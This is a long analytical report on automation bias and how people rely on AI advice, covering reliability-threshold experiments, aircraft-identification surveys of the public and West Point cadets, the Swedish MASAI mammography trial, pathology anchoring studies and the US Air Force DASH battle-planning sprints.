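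A good record seems to have made people slower to report small declines in an aid, but also less likely to report a decline when there was none. The fitted curves imply that when nothing had changed, a typical participant had about a 31 percent chance of reporting a decline in the 75 percent aid, compared with 9 percent for the 90 percent aid. When the drop was 10 points, the chance of a report was above 90 percent with both. These participants were checking every output and knew that a decline was possible, so a busy operator without that warning would presumably take longer to notice one.

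A reliable aid may also wear away the skill that a person needs to catch its errors. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this with a simple balance. People gain skill when they work actively on a case the AI gets wrong, and lose skill on cases they leave to the AI. To keep their skill from declining, they must work actively on at least a share h of cases:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from its failures and γ is how fast unused skill fades. If φ and γ are equal, people must stay active on 77 percent of cases when the AI fails 30 percent of the time, and on 98 percent when it fails 2 percent of the time. People must therefore do more work to remain competent backups for a better AI, which removes much of the benefit of having it.

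The result depends on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. If checking a correct answer taught them just as much, the share in this example would be 50 percent however reliable the AI was. *The Institutional Window* argues that such checking teaches little, because seeing the AI's suggestion first distorts a person's judgement. But that evidence concerns how well people decide in the moment, and is a weaker guide to what they learn over years of practice.

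### Whether 70 percent is a general limit

The evidence for harm below 70 percent comes from very few experiments. Every negative effect in Rein and colleagues' analysis came from two studies by the same research group, on similar tasks, and without those studies the data contain no crossover. Results at similar levels of reliability also vary widely, as this selection from the data shows.

| Task | Aid's reliability | Effect of the aid, in standard deviations |
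|---|---|---|
| Visual search, with nothing else to do | 67% | +2.89 and +3.23 |
| Air traffic control, by certified controllers | 67% | +0.07 |
| Drone flight with several tasks at once | 64% | −0.42 to −0.78 |
| Drone flight with several tasks at once | 80% | −0.33 and −0.02 |

Workload accounts for much of this. The aid helped in all 19 comparisons where participants had only the aided task to do. All nine negative effects came from secondary tasks in flight simulations, where people had to divide their attention. But no single-task comparison used an aid less than 67 percent reliable, so it is unclear how unreliable an aid must be before it harms the performance of someone with no other task.

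The unaided person's ability also matters. Students in the joystick experiment were already so good at spotting failures that even the perfect aid did not help them significantly, so a 60 percent aid could offer almost no help and could distract them in many ways. A tired or inexperienced person has more to gain. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues for this reason against dismissing AI that is only 60 or 70 percent accurate. If a researcher spots 80 percent of laboratory hazards and an AI spots 70 percent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percent, and catch 94 percent. The same AI would raise the share caught by a night-shift worker from 50 to 85 percent.

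That calculation is right about misses if the errors are independent and the person acts on every correct prompt. But it leaves out false alarms, so an AI that called everything a hazard would get a perfect score. The drone pilots show what can happen when false alarms compete for a busy person's attention.

Whether an aid helps also depends on whether people can see the raw data. Wickens and Dixon included only experiments in which people could look at the evidence themselves, so their threshold is the point below which using an aid is worse than looking at the evidence without one. When people have no other evidence and two answers are equally likely, they gain from following any aid that is right more than half the time. They often don't follow it consistently, though. Bartlett and McCarley mention experiments in which people agreed with an aid about as often as it was right. If an aid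 is right 70 percent of the time and the two answers are equally likely, agreeing with it 70 percent of the time gives 58 percent accuracy, 12 points less than always agreeing.

Reliability depends on which cases the testers count. Because signals were rare, one aid in Rein and colleagues' data was 95 percent reliable even though it caught only 40 percent of them. They had the same problem with the tool they had set out to assess, software that warns controllers when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. If they counted a large set of aircraft pairs for which the software correctly gave no warning, its reliability was above 72 percent, the top of their confidence interval for the crossover. If they counted none of those pairs, its reliability was below 39 percent, the bottom of the interval. They concluded that controllers would have to help decide which pairs belonged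 in the test, and that the tool needed its own experiments.

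## Target identification experiments with the public and West Point cadets

Most people in the laboratory studies had many trials to learn what their aid was like. A soldier given a new system may have to judge it from little more than a general opinion of AI and an assurance that someone has tested it. Two survey experiments by political scientists put people in roughly that position and asked them to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, a military task that anyone can attempt.

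### The nine-country experiment

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented the adult population, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit, and found out after each one whether they were right. They then judged ten more pictures, with either ten or seven seconds for each. In these pictures, some of the features were partly or completely hidden.

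After most answers, participants received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep their answer or change it. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and their first answer stood. The survey described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still going through them. The type of adviser, its description and whether its advice was right were all random. About half the advice was therefore wrong, and advisers described as extensively tested were no more accurate than the others.

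Participants answered before seeing any advice, so a change of answer shows the adviser's influence. Participants showed automation bias if they dropped a right answer because an algorithm recommended a wrong one. Those who kept a wrong answer despite the algorithm's correct recommendation may have been showing algorithm aversion, or may just have been confident. The design can't measure the other form of automation bias, assuming that nothing is wrong because a machine gives no alert, since participants always received advice before they could revise an answer.

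Horowitz and Kahn's main measure, the share of rounds with advice in which participants changed their answer, is blunter than this because it doesn't separate right advice from wrong. It came to 23 percent. Frequent switching is a sign of deference, but deference isn't always a mistake, since someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. Participants did hardly better than guessing on the five practice pictures, getting an average of 2.65 right, or 53 percent.

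### Experience of AI and claims about testing

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to trust it about the right amount. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. To test this prediction, they combined quiz answers, exposure to news and talk about AI, and experience with programming and AI applications into an index from 0 to 1.

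The predicted chance of switching after an algorithm's advice was 20 percent at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25 percent in between, and fell to 16 percent at the top. This rise and fall fits the theory, but the differences are small and few people had scores in the range where the chance declines. About three-quarters of participants scored below 0.32, and only 25 of some 9,000 answered both quiz questions fully. The 16 percent also appears to be the prediction for a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. At the highest recorded score, 0.86, the published coefficients imply about 19 percent, almost the same as for people with no background in AI.

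The direction of the switches is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of algorithm-prompted changes that corrected a mistake, instead of introducing one, rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. This is still a correlation, and people who know about AI may also be better at matching wing shapes.

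Describing the adviser as extensively tested made people more likely to switch, but only by about 1.7 percentage points for an algorithm and 1.6 for a human. People with above-average trust in AI responded to the description of the algorithm's testing, while those with below-average trust largely ignored it. Participants with perfect practice scores switched about 20 percent of the time for a tested algorithm and 16 percent for one still in testing. Those with low scores switched at about the same rate for both.

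People also seemed to hold humans and machines to different standards. When the adviser had finished testing, they switched their answers most often for the human, but when testing was incomplete, they switched more often for the algorithm. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect even an unfinished algorithm to make fewer mistakes than a half-trained analyst.

### West Point cadets and the public

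Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to US Army cadets at West Point. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course to take the survey, offering bonus points worth 0.1 percent of the course total, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

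Kahn and colleagues tested two competing hypotheses about automation bias. Cadets might be more prone to it than the public, because fast-moving combat encourages officers to delegate and few officers know in technical detail how AI fails. Or they might be less prone, because West Point teaches every cadet about AI and about making decisions with serious consequences. Under either hypothesis, the researchers expected cadets to show less algorithm aversion, since military training emphasises the use of decision aids.

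The test used only the algorithm's advice and only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to the algorithm's wrong answer, as a share of all easier rounds with its advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to the algorithm's wrong answer, as a share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted, with 95% confidence interval) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3%) | 8.3% (4.4–12.1%) |
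| Did not switch when the algorithm was right, as a share of all easier rounds with its advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The third row is the most useful, because it leaves out rounds in which the algorithm was right and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI. In a linear version of the same model, the gap is 10.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 18. The difference is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain, partly because the cadets made only 20 such errors in 516 rounds.

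Cadets also responded more than the public did to how thoroughly the adviser was said to have been tested. They switched 8.5 percent of the time for an adviser described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent for one still in testing, while the public switched at almost the same rate for both, 11.7 and 11.4 percent. These rates are about half those in the paper's summary tables, where cadets switched 14 percent of the time and the public 23 percent, so the comparison between descriptions is more reliable than the rates themselves.

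Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were better calibrated, meaning that their trust came closer to what the system warranted. In this experiment, though, the description of testing had nothing to do with accuracy, so the cadets were responding to a reassuring phrase. Paying attention to testing is generally sensible, because tested systems are usually better, but the experiment doesn't show whether the cadets would notice that a system with a good test record was performing badly in the field.

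The last row of the table is a poor measure of algorithm aversion, so the fact that the two groups are nearly equal there is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. The algorithm's advice was right in about half the rounds, so 45 percent of all rounds is about 90 percent of the rounds with right advice. Many of these participants must have chosen the right answer before the algorithm recommended it, and then kept it. A better measure would count only people whose first answer was wrong.

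The same problem affects the measure of automation bias, but there it probably makes the cadets' advantage look too small. Only people who start with the right answer can switch to a wrong one. If the cadets' first answers were right more often, as they were during practice, they had more chances to make this mistake and still made it less often.

### Whether training explains the difference

The cadets knew more about AI than the public sample, averaging 0.41 on the background index compared with 0.25. Fourteen percent of the cadets answered both quiz questions correctly. They were also warier of AI, with more disagreeing than agreeing that it is on balance more accurate than humans, while the public clearly tended to agree.

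The paper's regression gives little support for the idea that learning about AI protected the cadets from following wrong advice. After controlling for each person's group, neither background in AI nor trust in AI predicted who would follow such advice. The regression assumes a straight-line relationship, so it could miss the curve that Horowitz and Kahn described. Even so, something else about the cadets may explain their results.

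Skill at the task is an obvious possible explanation for the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets identified 77 percent of the practice pictures and the public 52 percent, so presumably more of the cadets could see when the algorithm was wrong. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five pictures measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment probably doesn't account for all of the difference in skill.

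The groups differed in other ways. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used AI chatbots. Kahn and colleagues argue that the delay doesn't matter, because recognising aircraft needs no knowledge of technology and most people are still beginners with AI. Yet they attribute some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to those three years. The public sample came from nine countries, while the cadets all came from one academy that selects its students, so selection as well as training could explain differences between the groups. The 236 cadets who volunteered may also have been more conscientious than the 293 who didn't take part.

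Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove training made the difference. A stronger test would be to give a randomly chosen half of the cadets a course on AI and compare the two halves, or at least to test the same cadets when they arrive and again when they graduate.

The cadets' advantage might not carry over to a command post. They took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, were in no danger, and dealt with one aircraft at a time, with no others waiting. The algorithm was also wrong about half the time, so the cadets never had the long run of good advice that makes people check an aid less carefully. An officer who has seen a system identify its last 500 targets correctly may be much more willing to accept its next identification.

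### Other experiments with military personnel

A larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, found algorithm aversion rather than the automation bias that many critics of military AI expected. It used a replica of an AI system that supports targeting decisions. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the machine. The gap was largest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

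These results measure something different from the aircraft task. A preference for human information is a mistake only if the machine's information is at least as good. Comparing approval rates for the two sources also doesn't show whether people approve too many strikes from both. Shereshevsky is cautious about the findings because they come from a single study, and calls for research into what makes people rely on AI more or less.

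The Australian experiment in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* did have right and wrong answers. In August and September 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops. The stranger pulled out either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera, and the trainees had to decide whether to shoot, which they did by clicking a mouse. Some films had on-screen labels like those of an AI system that identifies objects, and some of the labels were wrong.

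The labels made no statistically significant difference. In clear footage, trainees decided correctly 79 percent of the time with correct labels, 78 percent with none and 76 percent with incorrect ones. They had plenty of room to improve. In the fitted model, their chance of correctly holding fire was only 32 percent when a person in military clothing held an oddly shaped camera and the labels were wrong. Most trainees who made a wrong decision were confident that it was right.

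The experiment was small enough to miss a substantial effect. Only 27 trainees saw the blurred version of the films, where labels should matter most. When the films showed a person in uniform with a rifle, these trainees' estimated accuracy was 87 percent with incorrect labels and 70 percent with none, and even that gap was not statistically significant. It is also implausible that incorrect labels would improve accuracy, which suggests that chance had a large influence on the results.

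Studies of senior officers have mostly measured attitudes. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI used in strategic decisions. The survey varied the features of the systems described to see which raised trust. Officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was precise, and was subject to some human control and international oversight. These results contradict the idea that officers defer to machines uncritically, but people who describe sensible conditions for trust may still accept a bad recommendation under pressure.

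The case for training against automation bias therefore rests mainly on accidents and general reasoning. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine failures involving Tesla's Autopilot, airliners and US air defences, and recommend training along with better design and procedures. These case studies can show that operators misunderstood a system, but not how much training would have helped. None of the experiments with military personnel described here assigned training at random, so none shows that training improves calibration.

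Training that only warns people about AI's mistakes could make them ignore good advice. The Australian trainees were told before they started that the labels might be wrong. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that this warning may have led some of them to disregard all the labels, including the correct ones. The experiment can't show whether the warning had this effect, because every trainee received it. A useful course would have to teach people to tell good advice from bad, and a test of the course would have to count both the correct recommendations they reject and the wrong ones they accept.

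## AI in breast cancer screening

Screening mammograms are breast X-rays offered to women without symptoms. Radiologists spend about a minute reading each one and can ask a colleague to look too. If they suspect cancer, the woman has more tests before any treatment, so they can still correct a mistake. Doctors later find out which women had cancer, so researchers can measure how AI advice affects patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds that the strongest evidence of benefit in perceptual tasks comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, where AI has been tested in randomised trials.

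### How the Swedish trial shared out the reading

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The first randomised trial of AI for reading mammograms, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), used software to select which mammograms should get a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists.

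*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. A program called Transpara first gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads each mammogram that scores 9 or less. Two read each one that scores 10, and the second can see the first's conclusion, as is normal in that region. The radiologists know the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marks suspicious spots, but the radiologists read the image before they turn the marks on.

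The program adds a special flag to roughly the 1 percent of women at highest risk. The researchers told radiologists to recall these women for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Radiologists made every final decision, and two of them could decide difficult cases together at a consensus meeting.

The scores separated the women well. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues give a breakdown for the AI-supported half of the first 80,000 women.

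| AI score | Women | Radiologists per mammogram | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

This explains why removing most of the second readings did so little harm. Even if a second radiologist had doubled the number of cancers found among women with scores of 1 to 7, the gain would have been six more cancers from 30,464 more readings. Those readings would take about 600 hours at 50 an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues assume.

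The radiologists also rejected most of the program's strongest warnings. They recalled 189 of the 490 women with the special flag, and 136 of those recalled had cancer, a predictive value of 72 percent. If they had recalled all 490, it would have been about 28 percent, or a little more if some of the women they didn't recall had cancers that were undetected at the time.

### What the trial found

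*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They include cancers that the radiologists overlooked and cancers that grew quickly after the screening. The table combines these results with earlier ones from Hernström and colleagues, and takes the number of interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

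| Measure | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Predictive value of a recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29 percent more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44 percent fewer readings. Nobody timed the radiologists, but at 50 readings an hour, doing fewer readings would save about 970 hours.

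The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading would lead to at most 20 percent more of them. The rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial therefore narrowly met its goal but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's announcement has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its title. There were 11 fewer interval cancers with AI, but that difference could easily be chance.

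The rise in sensitivity should also be interpreted cautiously. The reported sensitivities match the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and interval cancers. Most of the rise therefore comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and little from the 11 fewer interval cancers. In total, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Random assignment should have made the true numbers similar, so most of the extra 65 are probably cancers that ordinary screening would have found in a later round, or that would never have made the woman ill.

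Finding more cancers early may save lives, but it can also lead to unnecessary treatment if the cancers are harmless. The types of cancer found are fairly encouraging, since most of the extra ones were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the low-grade in situ cancers that are most likely to be harmless. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in grade I, the least aggressive grade (100 with AI against 67 without). Later screening rounds should show whether the AI group has fewer advanced cancers.

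The results may also depend on who reads the mammograms. Sixteen radiologists at a single centre in Malmö read them all, and 14 had more than five years' experience. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists says that a British trial called EDITH is about to recruit patients, and warns that AI won't remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

An AI score can also help decide who gets an MRI after a mammogram. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustMRI, a trial for people whose mammogram looked clear but whose AI score was in the top 6.9 percent. The researchers randomly assigned them to have an MRI or not. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that women who had the scan had less than a fifth the rate of "early detection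 failure" of those who didn't. Because both groups had high scores, the comparison shows that MRI helps such women, but not whether AI chooses them better than another method would.

### Radiologists given wrong advice

In 2023, before most of these results existed, an experiment suggested that AI could badly mislead even very experienced radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers chose a category for each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

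| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The advice was right for 70 percent of the 40 test mammograms. Weighting the figures accordingly, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62 percent of the time, so they would have done better by following every suggestion. The very experienced radiologists were right about 71 percent of the time, about the same as the aid. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Only five radiologists were in the very experienced group, which is a small sample for estimating how much long experience helps.

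The experiment probably exaggerates the harm somewhat. Every case came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 mammograms without one. If those were difficult, part of the drop has nothing to do with AI. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since it may only change how soon a woman returns for another exam.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine readers did with and without AI when looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on brain scans. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. False alarms can mislead beginners,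 but experience seems to protect people better in some tasks than in others.

Having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's may also help. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* used this order with people reading X-rays. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If every error counts the same, the AI would have to be wrong about 74 percent of the time before it did more harm than good. Students gained about as much from right advice but lost 9.6 points from wrong advice, so for them the figure would be about 58 percent.

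### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

A more recent experiment added time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. A common method of DNA sequencing needs at least 25 percent tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the share, the laboratory may run the test on too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation that should guide treatment.

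The experts judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with estimates from a real AI system, which was highly accurate on about half of them. In each round they had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The AI's estimates reduced their typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

An AI aid can bring estimates closer to the truth on average and still change more decisions for the worse than for the better. When answers were scored by whether the estimate fell on the right side of 25 percent, experts who had been right alone switched to the AI's wrong answer in 38 of the 560 judgements made with AI, or about 7 percent. Experts who had been wrong switched to the AI's right answer in 29.

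The 7 percent is a rough measure of automation bias. It divides the harmful switches by all judgements, including those where the AI was right and could not have caused one, so the rate must be higher among cases where the AI was wrong. But people judging the same image two weeks apart sometimes change their answer, so a few of the 38 harmful switches may be ordinary inconsistency that happened to match the AI.

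Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to information that comes first. They fitted a model that predicts each final estimate from the expert's earlier estimate, which had a weight of 0.55, and the AI's, which had a weight of 0.44. Moving about halfway towards advice is reasonable if the adviser is independent and about as good as you are, but the experts also moved towards the AI, though by less, when its estimate was worse than their own. If a pathologist's first estimate is 20 percent and the AI's is 40, going halfway gives 30, and the sample wrongly passes the 25 percent limit.

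With the countdown, the weight on the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 harmful switches in each condition, but the average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 points with the countdown. With so few cases and such varied errors, that increase could be due to chance. A countdown also only partly reproduces the time pressure in a hospital, which comes from a backlog of cases and lets a pathologist spend longer on a hard case by hurrying the easy ones.

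### How AI can help overall and still mislead

Dratsch and colleagues measured how radiologists perform when the machine is wrong, while MASAI measured the result for everyone screened. If e is the share of advice that is wrong, then

overall accuracy = (1 − e) × accuracy with right advice + e × accuracy with wrong advice

Based on the figures for very experienced radiologists, overall accuracy is 71 percent when 30 percent of the advice is wrong, as in the experiment. If only 2 percent were wrong, it would be 82 percent, even though the radiologists would be just as easy to mislead. A good average result is therefore weak evidence of how people behave when the aid fails.

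MASAI may well include some automation bias. Lång and colleagues argue that the scores and marks did not cause any, because false alarms did not increase. That is reasonable evidence that radiologists weren't recalling women just because the software flagged their mammograms, but it doesn't show whether a low score made radiologists less careful and led them to miss a cancer they could have seen. In earlier studies, the same software gave a score of 10 to only 45 percent of the mammograms that came before an interval cancer. In MASAI, a single radiologist would have read the others, knowing that the software had rated them less risky. Some of the 82 interval cancers may have been missed this way, but the total suggests that gains elsewhere at least roughly offset them.

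The researchers wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew cancer was rare in a group, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was common. This use of base rates is sensible as long as the scores are good. Hernström and colleagues note that studies in Sweden and Hungary combined AI with a single radiologist in other ways and found only 4 to 5 percent more cancers than two radiologists did. They think MASAI's larger gain may come partly from showing radiologists the scores and marks, although the software also differed.

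Clinics can also hide the AI's result until the radiologists have decided. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's score. Mammograms with a high score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had suspected anything. This keeps the radiologists' judgements independent of the AI's, but it doesn't reduce the number of readings they do.

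Unlike the people in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, MASAI's radiologists could also learn from the tests on women they recalled. The increase in cancers found was 20 percent among the first 80,000 women and 29 percent over the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have become better at using the AI, though chance could also explain the change.

### What a military could copy

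The easiest part of the screening approach to copy is the use of a machine's risk estimates to decide which cases people check most closely. An intelligence unit with too much drone footage could have one analyst watch all of it and a second watch the riskiest tenth. Choosing the right risk to estimate is harder. Screening programmes mainly aim to avoid missing a cancer, so they give extra attention to the mammograms most likely to show one. In targeting, the worst error may be a strike on civilians, so the second reviewer should check the proposed strikes that would do most harm if the machine were wrong, including those where it is most confident.

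A low score is also harder to trust in war, because an enemy may disguise targets so that they score low. A military would need to fully review a random sample of low-scoring cases to check for this.

A second reviewer is practical for a staff preparing a strike over hours or days, but not for an air-defence crew with seconds to decide. As with the MRI scans, the review is more useful if it draws on different evidence, such as data from another sensor.

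Recall is much harder to copy in military use. About 70 percent of the women MASAI's radiologists recalled did not have cancer, which was acceptable because a recall only led to more tests. A commander can tolerate a similar share of false alarms when the response is to send a drone for a closer look, but not when it is to fire a missile, because no later test can undo the mistake.

Follow-up is possible in exercises, where the organisers know which targets are real, but much harder in war. MASAI's researchers had biopsies, a cancer registry and two years in which missed cancers could appear. After a strike, the evidence may be under rubble. Nobody systematically checks the people and buildings that the system didn't select, so a military can investigate its strikes and still have little idea how many real targets it missed.

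In MASAI, the software failed on 342 mammograms, and the clinic went back to its usual procedure for them. During a full outage, a clinic that had cut its staff to match the lower workload would need its remaining radiologists to do about 1.8 times as many readings, unless it made women wait longer for their results. A command post under attack can't postpone its decisions, so it would have to keep enough trained people to work without the AI, which removes much of the saving in staff.

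## The US Air Force's battle-planning experiments

An air battle manager decides which aircraft and weapons to use against each target as an operation unfolds. A single task can involve several units. Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager quoted in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), gives the example of a weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link. Finding this combination takes a long time.

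In 2025 the US Air Force began testing whether AI could speed up battle planning, in two-week experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the third sprint, the Air Force judged 97 percent of the best AI tool's plans viable, compared with 48 percent of people's plans.

### How the sprints work

The Air Force divides command and control into 52 kinds of decision, 13 of which belong to battle management. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* describes three consecutive decisions among the 13. A battle manager decides whether an object should become a target, picks the best available weapon, and then plans everything else the attack needs. The first three sprints tested tools for these steps in the same order, one step per sprint.

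The planning step is the most complicated because it covers supporting aircraft, routes, timing and where every participant should end up afterwards. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for DAF Generate Battle COAs Sprint Week* (2024), people made nearly all of these decisions, using software that only displayed information.

Each sprint starts with battle managers working through a simulated operation with their normal tools to provide a baseline. Software teams then watch the battle managers, write AI tools to help them, and try the tools in similar scenarios while the battle managers give feedback, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025). The work takes place in an unclassified office in Las Vegas so that companies without security clearances can take part.

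### DASH-1: decisions seven times faster

In April 2025 four companies and a team of military coders built tools that recommend what to do about an object, from attacking it to resupplying it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports the Air Force's initial analysis, which found that battle managers' average decision time fell sevenfold with the tools. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Its errors were "on par with human error".

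The speed figure is for people using the tools, but the error figure covers only the software's own answers. The Air Force didn't publish an error rate for the decisions people made with the tools, which is the rate a commander would care about most.

It also gave no percentages, so "on par" could mean that both were nearly always right or that both were often wrong. If the error rates were equal, three times as many valid solutions also means about three times as many invalid ones. For example, if people produced 7 valid solutions and 3 invalid ones, software with the same error rate would produce 9 invalid solutions along with its 21 valid ones.

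Practice may explain some of the gain in speed. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that the US and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. They would probably have been somewhat faster the second time anyway. Giving half the crews the tools first would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the AI.

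### DASH-2: ten plans in eight seconds

The second sprint, in July 2025, tested tools for choosing a weapon. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, a member of the team running the sprints, told reporters that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI produced ten in about eight seconds. The AI was 400 times as fast per plan, according to a calculation in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

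Other figures from the same sprint are quite different. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports 30 times as many options as people produced alone. Ten plans against three is only about three times as many. These figures may describe different tools or different parts of the task, but the Air Force hasn't explained the differences, so the 400-fold figure is better treated as one example than as an average.

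Officials also gave different impressions of the plans' quality. The Department of War said the software was as accurate as people. Claude said that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future. Both can be true, because people make mistakes too. If the crews and the software each got 70 percent of their plans right, they would be equally accurate, but 30 percent of the software's plans would still be wrong.

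Claude described the errors as subtle. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, is a plan that uses an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Such a plan can look sensible if the weapon suits the target and the aircraft can carry it, so a reviewer would find the mistake only by checking the plan against the weather forecast.

Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit hosting the sprints, told DefenseScoop that some results were inaccurate because the Air Force hadn't given the software any weather variables. A person would consider the weather without being told to. The developers also had only two weeks, and Claude expected more time would let them build in the missing checks.

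The most hopeful figure from DASH-2 is an estimate that one change to an algorithm would have raised the validity of one company's recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent. No published account describes a second run with the fix in place. If the estimate is right, a single fault caused at least two-thirds of that tool's errors.

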